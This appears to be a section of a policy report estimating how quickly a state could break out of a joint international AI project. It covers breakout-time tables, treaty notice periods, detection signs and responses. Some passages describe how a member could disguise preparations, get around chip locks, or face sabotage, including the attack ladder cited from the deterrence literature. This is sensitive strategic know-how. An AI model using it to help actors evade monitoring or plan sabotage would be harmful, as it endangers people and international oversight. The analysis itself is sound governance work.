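The ranges below combine the schedule model with the other results. They are illustrative, since most inputs are assumptions. The shorter figures are for a member that spent about nine months preparing its staff and methods before leaving, and the longer ones are for a member that prepared nothing.

In the first table, the member has no usable copy of any strong model and wants to match the capability the project had on the day the member left. The remote locks on the chips have failed or never existed. Times are in months.

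| Input | Large host | Small host | Supplier that can get chips elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of project compute | 50% | 6.25% | None |
| Compute ready | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 12 to 43 |
| Staff ready | 0 to 3 | 3 to 12 | 3 to 12 |
| Methods ready | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Longest of the three | 1 to 6 | 3 to 12 | 12 to 43 |
| Training run | 1.6 to 6.6 | 10 to 53 | 3.3 |
| Finishing | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
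| **Breakout time** | **5 to 17** | **15 to 69** | **17 to 50** |

The training time for each of the two hosts is 100 days, the length of the original run, divided by the host's share. At the short end of the range, the project used a quarter of its compute for that run, and at the long end it used all of it. The small host's ten months also allow for three months of improvement in methods, at a rate that cuts the compute needed to a third each year. The supplier builds a site large enough to repeat the run in 100 days. Its build times range from the fastest gigawatt plan to the slowest build in Epoch AI's data, about 3.6 years.

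The second table covers hosts that start from a copy of a strong model. Further research takes the place of training and finishing.

| Input | Large host with the project's weights | Small host with the project's weights | Small host with an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing line | A decisive lead of 12 months' progress | A dangerous capability 3 months beyond the project's | The project's exit-day capability |
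| Share of project compute | 50%, all used for research | 6.25%, all used for research | 6.25%, all used for research |
| Longest of compute, staff and methods | 1 to 6 | 3 to 12 | 3 to 12 |
| Further research | 3.9 to 17 | 2.3 to 9.3 | 8 to 21 |
| **Breakout time** | **5 to 23** | **5 to 21** | **11 to 33** |

For the large host, the shorter research time applies if the project has been paused for two years and the host can still buy chips. The longer time applies if the pause has just begun and the host can no longer buy them. The small host cannot buy chips in any of the cases. If it has the project's weights, its shorter time also assumes a two-year pause. If it uses an open model, the range reflects a lag of three to ten months. All the research times assume that the other members stay paused and that nothing more leaks from the project.

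A large host could well break out faster than the middle of its range suggests. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national AI project in the United States could bring the growth of computing power forward by two years, and an American government that had just left a joint project would have a strong reason to start one. If the large host also lost the weights, it would have to retrain a model before it could build a decisive lead. That step would raise its breakout time to 9 to 34 months, so keeping the weights from it would give the others roughly four to eleven more months.

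Without any model to copy, the small host's range is almost too wide to be useful. Most of the width comes from not knowing whether the project's largest run used a quarter of its compute or all of it, which the other members could check in their own records. The three AI companies took about a year and a half to match the model that was leading when they were founded. That is near the bottom of this range, but they could buy chips and a small host could not. With an open model to start from, even the slowest case takes less than three years.

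The supplier's range applies only if another country sells it chips or if it leaves together with a host. Otherwise it would have to make its own chips, and no country's record gives a basis for estimating how long that would take. A supplier could shorten its wait by helping a company build an ordinary commercial data center before leaving. If that site were ready on the day of exit, staff would take the longest to put in place, and the short end of the range would fall from 17 months to about eight.

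## Notice, detection and response

A long breakout time protects the other members only if they notice that a member is breaking out, agree on a response and carry it out, and the response works before the defector finishes.

Take a small host that has prepared its staff and methods and starts from an open model. By the estimates above, it could match the project's exit-day capability 11 months after seizing its site. Suppose the others need one month to establish what it is doing, three to agree on a response, two to put it into force, and three more before it stops the work. In months from the day the host starts:

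| | Seizure without notice | Seizure after four months' notice | Secret start, found after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others learn of it | 0 | 4 before | 4 |
| They know what the host is doing | 1 | 3 before | 5 |
| They agree on a response | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| The response is in force | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| The host's work stops | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| The host would have finished | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| **Margin** | **2** | **6** | **−2** |

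The length of each step is an assumption, but the members have little time to spare even if they decide fairly quickly. A large host could finish in five months at its fastest, so the same nine-month response would come four months too late. The members could save four months by agreeing on the penalties in advance and applying them automatically when someone seizes a site. This would gain as much time as four months' notice, without depending on the leaver's cooperation.

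The example also assumes that the response stops the work completely. If it only halved the host's speed from month nine, the host would finish in month 13 instead of month 11.

### How much notice a treaty can require

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. This matches the time taken by the fastest data center build so far, so a member could leave by the time a newly equipped outsider was ready to train. Finke assumes that members can't reliably see an outsider's buildup coming. If they could track chips well, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period. If there were no capable outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

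A joint project should base its notice period on how long its members need to respond. In the example, the members need nine months to respond and the large host needs five to break out, so the minimum notice is again four months, though only by coincidence. Adding a six-month margin for error would raise the notice period to ten months.

Ten months would not be unusual. Most of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) require more than four months, and so do some of the best-known treaties:

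| Agreement | Notice required | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
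| New START | 3 months | Nobody |

Long notice periods can make a treaty more attractive to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarizes the usual argument: a state knows that it can leave if circumstances change, and that other members can't suddenly leave to exploit it.

The Paris Agreement shows how much a delay can achieve. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement's waiting periods postponed it until November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The new administration rejoined, so the United States was out for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). However, the United States had no joint equipment to seize and would have gained little by leaving early. A government that expects to build decisive AI in five months has a much stronger reason to ignore a waiting period.

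A state that plans to leave can also use the notice period to prepare. Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, the year its navy began designing the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. Construction began in 1937, less than a year after the treaty expired. Russia avoided giving notice under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, by announcing that it was suspending its participation. A member of a joint AI project could do the same by closing its site to the other members while formally remaining in the project, so the project's treaty should count such a closure as leaving.

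The Vienna Convention, the main treaty on treaties, sets the rules for leaving agreements that, like Forethought's draft, have no withdrawal article. A member can leave only if the others consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In the last two cases, the member must give twelve months' notice. Leaving out a withdrawal clause therefore gives the other members a stronger legal position than the four-month clause would, but it may also put off countries that want a lawful way out.

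### North Korea's exit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nearly all countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, is the closest precedent. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), its drafters based the withdrawal clause on one from an earlier treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The drafters added that a withdrawing state must also notify the UN Security Council and state which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

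North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice the day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) explains North Korea's argument that it had already served all but one day of the notice period a decade earlier. Many countries still don't accept that the withdrawal was valid.

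There were warning signs before North Korea left the treaty. It had expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, and four days before it announced its withdrawal, the agency's board had called on it to cooperate urgently. North Korea restarted its plutonium-producing reactor in February 2003 and extracted plutonium from stored fuel that year. Talks with the United States, China and others began in August. North Korea said in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and it tested one on October 9, 2006, 45 months after leaving the treaty.

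The Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test. In June 2009, more than six years after North Korea's withdrawal, the Council adopted Resolution 1874, which demanded that North Korea immediately retract it (Nautilus Institute, *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*).

The other governments had 45 months before North Korea's nuclear test, and a longer breakout time would probably not have helped them. They disagreed about how much pressure to apply, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. They had less time than that to prevent a bomb, however, because North Korea probably had enough plutonium for one long before it tested.

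Other members of the NPT tried to close the loophole. The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) proposed that the three-month notice period should start only when the leaver sends written notice to every member and the Security Council, and that no other statement could shorten it. It would also have made it a violation in itself to prepare an exit in order to pursue a military nuclear program. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, backed a similar rule on notice in *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a working paper for the treaty's review conference. They wanted the IAEA to take a final inventory of the leaver's nuclear items during the notice period. The conference ended without an agreed document.

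Iran may be the next test of the notice rule. Its lawmakers were debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership. Three months' notice would lengthen the warning only if Iran waited until the notice period ended before starting to build a bomb.

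### Signs that a member is breaking out

A member preparing to leave a joint AI project would find it hard to hide everything:

| Sign | How the others would see it | How the member could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls its specialists | Staff lists | Bring them home a few at a time, as normal rotation |
| The work on its chips changes | Usage logs | Run the new work under an approved project's name |
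| It bars inspectors | At once | Blame a safety problem, which might gain a few weeks |
| It buys chips | Sellers' records | Order through private companies |
| It builds data centers | Satellite images, electricity use | Present them as commercial |
| It copies code and data | Access logs | Spread the copying over months of ordinary work |

Some preparations give almost no outward sign. A government can decide to leave, choose a team and plan its first training run without telling the project. The team could also find a better algorithm and keep it to itself.

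AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments rely too much on what they can count, mainly chips and data centers. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because much of its strength came from better methods. Counting can also cause false alarms. A country that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service might appear to be racing toward superintelligence, and a rival might attack it needlessly.

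Members of a joint project start with better information than rivals have. They know who the leading specialists are and what a large training run looks like in the logs, and their own engineers may work at the site. Most of that access ends on the day a state leaves, so it helps the remaining members notice preparations more than it helps them follow the breakout itself.

Diverting even a small share of a large site's chips can be valuable. If a host secretly used a tenth of a site with a million H100-equivalent chips, it could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about nine and a half months, under the same assumptions as before. Inspectors whose measurements were only accurate to within 10% might miss the diversion. Continuous logs that account for nearly every chip would be much better than occasional visits.

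The member might also use chips outside the project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests looking for hidden chips through a combination of supply-chain records, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to see a suspicious site. These methods are also suitable for monitoring the supplier, because it would have to obtain chips and build a data center before it could train anything.

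No single sign is strong evidence of a breakout. If each of the eight smaller founders innocently set off an alarm once every two years, there would be four false alarms a year. The first response should therefore take little effort and be easy to reverse, such as a challenge inspection within a few days. Refusing the inspection would be much stronger evidence than the original alarm.

### Whether a year would have been enough for Iran

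The dispute over Iran's one-year breakout time was partly about whether other governments could stop a breakout within a year. Brookings was confident that they could, because inspectors would notice an open breakout quickly, "prompting an immediate response". The Foreign Policy Research Institute was much more doubtful. If a violation were hidden, governments would also have to confirm it before they could agree on a response.

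The confidence seems justified for an open breakout if the response is military. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants within ten days of each other. Both needed far less than a year to act once they had decided to attack.

Deciding how to respond took much longer. The 2015 deal had an unusually fast procedure for restoring UN sanctions. It took 30 days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019, but Britain, France and Germany didn't start the procedure until August 2025. By then, Iran's breakout time had fallen from about a year to a week or two, and the bombing had already happened. Iran had broken its limits one step at a time, so the one-year countdown had no obvious starting day.

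A year was therefore probably long enough to bomb Iran during an open breakout, but too short to rely on sanctions against a hidden or gradual one. Iran never made an open dash for a bomb, so we can't confirm this from the historical record.

A joint AI project could be slower still, depending on its voting rules. Under Forethought's draft treaty, enforcement is a major decision, so the United States would have enough votes to block any penalty against itself. Even with its votes suspended, a penalty would need two thirds of the remaining 25 votes. If outsiders had bought no shares, the other eight founders would hold 15 of those votes, or 60%, so they would need support from some of the countries in good standing that share the other ten. Automatic penalties would avoid the vote, though somebody would still have to establish that a seizure had happened.

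### What the others can do

The responses differ greatly in speed, and most work better against a small host or a supplier than against the United States. These are rough judgments:

| Response | Time until it matters | Large host | Small host | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chip supply and maintenance | Months to years | Weak | Strong | Strong, but it can retaliate |
| Demand equipment back | Up to a year | Very weak | Useful if it cooperates | Nothing to return |
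| Cancel its stake | Days | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Impose sanctions | A month to several years | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Speed up the project | About two months | Uncertain | Strong | Strong |
| Sabotage | Days, if prepared | Very dangerous | Most feasible | Little to attack at first |

Governments can stop selling chips in a day, but the chips already in place keep working. The cutoff hurts a small host mainly by preventing it from building a larger site, which could more than halve its training time. Ending maintenance adds to the delay as broken chips accumulate. The other states could withhold Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips from the United States, but a host with half the project's compute would probably finish before the shortage affected it. A cutoff would badly hurt a supplier without chips, but that supplier could respond by withholding its own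 products, which would hurt the other states too.

The idea of demanding equipment back comes from nuclear trade. The EU's 2005 paper proposed that a state leaving the NPT should freeze its use of nuclear equipment bought abroad, with steps toward the freeze starting as soon as it gave notice. The equipment would then be dismantled or returned under IAEA control. The 39 states called for return or dismantling only if the supplier requested it, with permanent safeguards on whatever stayed behind. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, the Security Council in 2009 encouraged exporters to include in their contracts a right to the return of the equipment and any plutonium or enriched uranium made with it.

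These proposals would have made little difference in North Korea, which had built its plutonium reactor itself. They fit AI better, because nearly everything at a seized site would come from abroad. The project could own the chips and lend them to the site. Under the equivalent of the plutonium rule, the project would also own any model the host trained on those chips, although the host could return a model and keep a copy.

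Returning the chips would also take time. xAI added about 100,000 chips to Colossus in three months. At the same pace, engineers would need a year to remove 400,000 chips from a site, and could recover only a third of them during a four-month notice period. The members should therefore remove the most important parts first, perhaps the networking equipment, without which the chips can't easily train a large model together. All this depends on the host letting the engineers in. A host that seized the site wouldn't, but because the project would still own the chips, repair companies elsewhere would have a legal reason to refuse to work on them.

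The project can cancel a leaver's stake almost immediately, but the stake may be worth less than what the leaver took. Suppose the project owns sixteen sites like Abilene, which cost $31.2 billion each, and its shares are worth what the sites cost. A small founder's 1.9% would be worth about $9 billion. The site it seized would be worth more than three times as much. To make up the difference, each small host would have to leave a deposit of about $22 billion, roughly 9% of New Zealand's annual output. The penalty affects a supplier that hosts nothing the most, because it would lose its $9 billion and gain no data center. The stakes could become far more valuable if the project succeeded in building AGI, but a defector presumably expects to do well on its own.

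Sanctions can begin within a month if the members have agreed on the procedure beforehand, but they take much longer to do serious economic damage. A government could also keep its data centers running while the rest of the economy suffered. The Netherlands and New Zealand depend heavily on trade, so the prospect of sanctions might influence whether they leave. Sanctions would probably do little to interrupt a training run already under way.

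The other members can also speed up their own work. A defector progressing at half the project's full pace can't catch up as long as the project moves faster than that. If a paused project can restart in two months, this is one of the quickest responses, and it doesn't require access to the defector's territory. It works well against a small host or a supplier. If the United States left, however, it would keep half the compute and most of the developers, so the remaining members might progress more slowly than it did. The larger drawback is that the members would have to end the pause they formed the project to make possible, and they might cut back on safety testing to stay ahead.

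### Sabotage

The remaining option is to damage the defector's program directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the strongest AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could begin with secret cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if necessary, bomb data centers. Hendrycks et al. argue that sabotage is relatively easy, so the great powers are already close to MAIM.

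Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks the possible attacks from least to most severe: cyberattacks, covert physical sabotage (such as hiring criminals to cut cables), assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it delays the target by at least six months, and gives about a 25% chance that these dynamics between the United States and China will slow AI development by that much. The estimate multiplies three guesses: a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it then carries out effective attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

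A six-month delay would lengthen the large host's fastest breakout from five months to eleven, so a response that takes nine months would arrive in time. But the large host is the United States, which has nuclear weapons and could treat even a limited attack as an act of war. Delaney notes that the United States could also move the work to hardened underground sites or spread it over many places.

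Sabotage looks more practical against a small host. The host may have only one important site, and its former partners would know the software and the layout. They would still need to prepare before a seizure, because finding a way in afterward may take months. The kill switches and chip licenses described earlier would make sabotage unnecessary, if they worked. A supplier would have no large data center to sabotage until it had built one, but its former partners could interfere with chip shipments and construction.

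One of Delaney's main objections to MAIM is that there is no clear point at which a rival's progress becomes dangerous enough to attack. A joint project has a better trigger, since a member either has seized a site or hasn't. If a member works secretly elsewhere, the problem returns, and the false alarms warned about in AI Frontiers would do much more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

Good security also makes sabotage harder. Delaney suggests that governments that want MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them without using missiles. A joint project needs that level of security to stop outsiders from stealing its weights. If a host seizes the site, those defenses also protect the host from its former partners.

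## Whether a longer interval keeps members from leaving

A member that expects the others to stop it in time may decide not to leave at all. This is the best outcome a long breakout time could bring, because the others would never have to cut off chips, sabotage a data center or restart a race. For it to work, five things have to be true:

1. Members leave when they expect to gain something before the others can respond.
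2. A longer breakout time makes a timely response more likely.
3. The others would in fact respond.
4. The restraints hold every member that is able to leave.
5. States would still join on those terms.

The argument that a longer breakout time would give the other members time to respond is strong. It is much less clear that they would respond, or that the restraints would work on the United States.

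### Leaving for gain and leaving out of fear

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a rational state would break out for gain. They argue that any AI powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be too dangerous to race for. Rivals might attack to stop it, the developer might lose control of it, and the few people in charge of it could take over the winning country. States would therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only if they expected others to.

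In their example, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, members would leave mainly out of fear that a partner was about to leave. A long breakout time would still help, because a member has less to fear from a partner that needs years to catch up. But Katzke and Futerman are discussing an agreement not to build superintelligence. The founders of Forethought's project would have agreed to build it together, so they presumably think the danger is manageable. A government that believes this has more to gain from winning the race to build it.

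A simple model by Aarne and Petrie shows how much depends on that belief. Set the value of staying in an agreement at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A state then has no reason to leave as long as

W · (1 − D) · p < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to leave wins. If W is 1.5 and D is 10%, leaving makes sense only for a state that thinks it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If W is 2, a 56% chance is enough. If W is 1.5 and D is above a third, leaving never makes sense.

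Breakout time matters here because it affects p. If the other members notice quickly and can still catch up, the first to leave has little more than an even chance of winning. A long, unnoticed head start could raise that chance well above 74%.

Some governments leave for reasons other than gain or fear, as Britain did with Galileo and the United States did with the Paris Agreement. A longer breakout time would not have prevented either exit. It would still matter when a government that had left over an unrelated quarrel was deciding whether to build AI on its own.

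### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan works out how the response window affects deterrence in a game between two governments that have agreed to pause. Each can keep the agreement or secretly continue developing AI. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and full control over the future is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs are:

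| Outcome for one government | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. They end up racing, although both would prefer the pause.

Now suppose inspectors would catch a cheater at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other government can still respond effectively for w months. The chance that the inspectors find nothing in that time is e^(−mw). If they do find something, the other government restarts its own program and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

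e^(−mw) · (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which gives

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.38

The number ξ measures the temptation to break out. With a window of 12 months, the inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. That gives them a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, which is enough to deter cheating because a successful cheater gains 0.7 over the pause, while one that gets caught loses 1.5.

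For any window, the inspectors need the same 32% chance of success. A longer window lets them reach it with less work, and so at a lower cost. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each government 27 times m. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the amount by which the pause is better than a race:

| Response window | Findings needed per month | Cost to each government | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.077 | 2.1 | No |
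| 6.9 months | 0.056 | 1.5 | Only just |
| 12 months | 0.032 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 24 months | 0.016 | 0.4 | Yes |

In this example, a pause is impossible if the window is shorter than 6.9 months. Response time is added to that, so if a government needs two months to restart its program, breakout time has to be at least 8.9 months.

Deterring a breakout is much easier than stopping one. With just enough monitoring to deter a cheater, a government that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government might take that risk because it misjudged the odds or cared more about winning than Gan assumes. Cutting its chance of success to 10% within a 12-month window would take 0.19 findings a month, which costs more than three times what the pause is worth. Even if both governments spent the full 1.5, the chance would be 51%, and lowering it to 10% would take a 41-month window. A project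 that worries about a reckless member therefore needs a much longer breakout time than a project that only wants to deter a cautious member.

The game also has only two players, and every finding is public and true. Deterrence would probably be harder in a nine-member project with several false alarms a year. Even with adequate monitoring, both governments may race if each expects the other to.

### When breakout time might not matter

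A result in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) seems to make breakout time irrelevant. In the paper's model, two states can always agree to limit arms if inspections reveal only whether a state is cheating, even if one state could arm very quickly and the other could respond only slowly.

They reason that perfect inspections would reveal cheating at once, so the cheater would arm and the other side would respond, each as quickly as it would have without an agreement. Neither side would therefore be worse off for having signed, and both would save the cost of an arms race for as long as the agreement lasted.

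That seems right for a treaty that only limits what states build for themselves. But a joint project gives its members trained staff, working data centers and methods they would not otherwise have. If one leaves, the others face a stronger rival than they would have without the project, even if they notice on the first day. Breakout time therefore matters more for a joint project than for an ordinary arms limit.

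### Whether the others would respond

In Gan's game, the other government responds to a breakout by restarting AI development, and this threat deters a cheater only if the cheater believes it. When the inspectors report a breakout, the other government has already paid for the monitoring. It can either restart and race, which is worth 1.0, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.6. Compared with waiting, racing recovers control worth 1.2, after allowing for the risk that nobody survives, but adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in danger. Restarting is therefore the better choice, so the threat is believable.

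If the chance of catastrophe when both governments race were above 53% instead of 40%, with everything else the same, the other government would rather wait than race. A cheater that knew this could ignore the threat to race, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Gan also runs the model with the much larger risks of the scenario behind it, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. With these risks, the threat to restart is not believable when the pause begins. It becomes believable after 6.1 months, because safety research has by then made a race less likely to end in catastrophe. By month 10.4 the response window is too short, so the agreement can hold only for the roughly four months in between.

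The problem remains when a race is less dangerous. If a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to start one is believable from the beginning, but avoiding it is worth less, so within days the governments are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring. These figures depend on assumed values, but it seems that a threat to race is hard to believe when racing is very dangerous, and that governments won't pay much to prevent a race that is fairly safe.

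Governments might try to strengthen the threat by promising to restart no matter what happens. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic promise can change a state's choice when its survival is at stake. A joint project should therefore rely on responses that its members would still want to carry out when the time came. Disabling a small host's site is one such response, because the other members would lose little. A threat to destroy everyone's data centers is much harder to believe, as the critics of Plan A pointed out.

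Locks on chips can also make it harder for other members to respond to a breakout. Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement in which every chip enforces a shared set of rules. If one state secretly finds a way around the lock, it can start racing while the others may still need time to unlock their own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only checks what chips are doing would probably be more stable, since everyone can abandon it immediately. The exception is a breakout so fast that it could be decisive within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025.

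For a joint project, the choice depends partly on which member is likely to leave. Locks are useful against a small host, but if a large host has found a way around them, they could slow down the remaining members rather than the host that is leaving.

### The member with half the compute

By the earlier estimates, a large host could break out in as little as five months, while a small host without a strong model to copy would need at least 15. In Gan's example, deterring the large host takes three times as much monitoring as deterring the small one. Five months is also below the 6.9-month minimum, so neither side would pay for that much monitoring. The example's numbers are illustrative. Different values would change the minimum, but the large host would still be harder to deter.

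An agreement between equals can't hold for long either. In Gan's example, if a government needs a lead of 12 months' progress to win decisively, the agreement can last 12.4 months before growing compute makes the response window too short. If the government needs a lead of only six months' progress, the agreement can't start.

The other founders also need enough strength to respond. With Gan's values, restarting is worthwhile only for a government that expects to hold more than a third of the control in the race that follows. The eight smaller founders might reach a third if they acted together, since they hold half the compute, but most of the developers would be on the American side. No founder with 6% of the compute would reach a third alone. Restraints that bind only the small members therefore lengthen the breakout time of the states least likely to win a race and weaken the only states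 that could respond to the United States.

If the kill switches and divided weights in Forethought's plan both worked, the large host's breakout time would rise to between 9 and 34 months, which is above Gan's minimum even with two months to restart. If the United States could defeat both, nothing else in the plan would slow it down much.

A second reply is that the United States would have less reason to leave, because it would already control most of what the project did. In Gan's game, a government's temptation depends on its share of control if it stays:

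| Share of control | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 6% | 70% |

The last row exaggerates the danger from a small host, because it assumes that a successful breakout would give the host complete control. Still, the pattern helps explain why it might make sense to give the United States 52% of the equity, since a state that already gets most of the benefits has less to gain by taking the rest.

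This makes an American exit less likely because it gives the United States much of what it might have left the project to get. But the smaller founders would then have to worry more about how the United States behaved inside the project.

The restraints also leave a gap for states that can make their own chips. Aarne and Petrie note that such a state could leave gradually by producing chips without locks. The other members would have time to react. Today no single state has the whole supply chain for leading chips, but that protection would weaken if the United States or China built one.

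### Quick exit as protection

A small member with no plan to leave might still want to be able to leave quickly before the project's permanent terms are settled. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then a small founder's half-trained staff and older chips might be worth little outside the project, and it would be bargaining with a country that no longer needed it.

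The nuclear debate includes a strong version of this worry. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a founding book of the field, treats arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. These states have to ask how safe they would be if the cooperation ended. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Schelling imagined that after disarmament perhaps a dozen countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to attack each other's nuclear facilities. In a crisis, he wrote, "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt."

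In a disarmed world, a country that rearmed slowly would be vulnerable to one that rearmed quickly. Each country would therefore want to shorten its own breakout time, even if it wanted everyone else's to be long. A member of a joint AI project would be in the same position, because a long breakout time is safe for it only if its partners have one too.

Analysts disagree about whether fast rearmament would make the world safer. The Hudson Institute published a paper arguing that deterrence without weapons, based on the ability to rebuild them, deserves consideration as a way to discourage breakout. Schelling feared that the same ability would turn every crisis into a nuclear one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the urge to strike first is far from irresistible, and that a state would have good reasons to hesitate before rebuilding its weapons.

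The ability to leave quickly probably protects a state less in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country that builds its first few bombs a year after its rival can still deter an attack, but one that leaves an AI project a year after its rival may face an opponent that has pulled even further ahead. For a small host, being able to leave quickly would be useful mostly as a bargaining threat before anyone had a decisive lead.

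### Inspections as a threat

States may also refuse to join because of what inspections would reveal. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also show an enemy where to strike, and the inspected state can't be sure the enemy won't use what it learns.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They conclude that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because the inspectors never got enough access, other governments could not be sure the programs had ended, and that uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war.

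Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept broad arms limits without inspections. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

A joint AI project would avoid some of this, because all the members would already have people at its data centers. Inspectors would have difficulty looking for secret computing elsewhere, perhaps on military bases. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about keeping advanced AI training separate from military AI, because training the most advanced AI takes very large sites that are easy to recognize, and a state could run its military AI somewhere else. They concede this would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or needed much less compute.

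A member can also accept more inspection if it benefits more from the agreement. In Gan's example, both governments could agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. This would cut the risk during a pause by about a third and reduce the shortest workable response window from 6.9 months to 5.4. A project that makes its members safer therefore needs less breakout time to keep them.

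### Two projects with different locks

Two hypothetical projects illustrate how much it matters who controls the locks. Both have the same nine founders and the same data centers, half of which are in the United States, and all their chips need a new license every week. In the first project, six of the nine founders must sign each license, while in the second only the United States signs.

| Event | All founders hold the locks | Only the United States does |
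|---|---|---|
| A small host seizes its site | Any four of the others can stop its chips | The United States can stop its chips |
| The United States seizes its half | Any four of the others can stop its chips | Nobody can stop its chips |
| The United States threatens a small member over trade | It needs three partners to cut off the chips | It can cut them off alone |
| Four founders quarrel with the rest | They can stop every site | They can stop nothing |

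If the locks work, a small host faces the same obstacle in both projects. The second project might even be better for dealing with small hosts, because one government can act faster than four. But the United States could leave that project at any time, and the other founders could not restart their own work without its permission. They would have given it control over their half of the compute as well. Other countries might therefore be better off staying out and buying ordinary chips.

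The first project is safer to join but easier for a member to disrupt. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could find a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuse to sign for everyone else's chips. The six-signature rule offers some protection, since the state would need three allies to block the others. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that locked chips could always allow a basic level of computing, such as running models already approved as safe. A dispute would then stop new training without shutting down the systems that hospitals and companies rely on.

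The United States would probably object to the first project, because its partners could shut it out. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block any change to the rules. A compromise would be to require signatures from the United States and five other founders, so that neither side could continue without the other. This would give every member a long breakout time, but it would also let one government halt the whole project.

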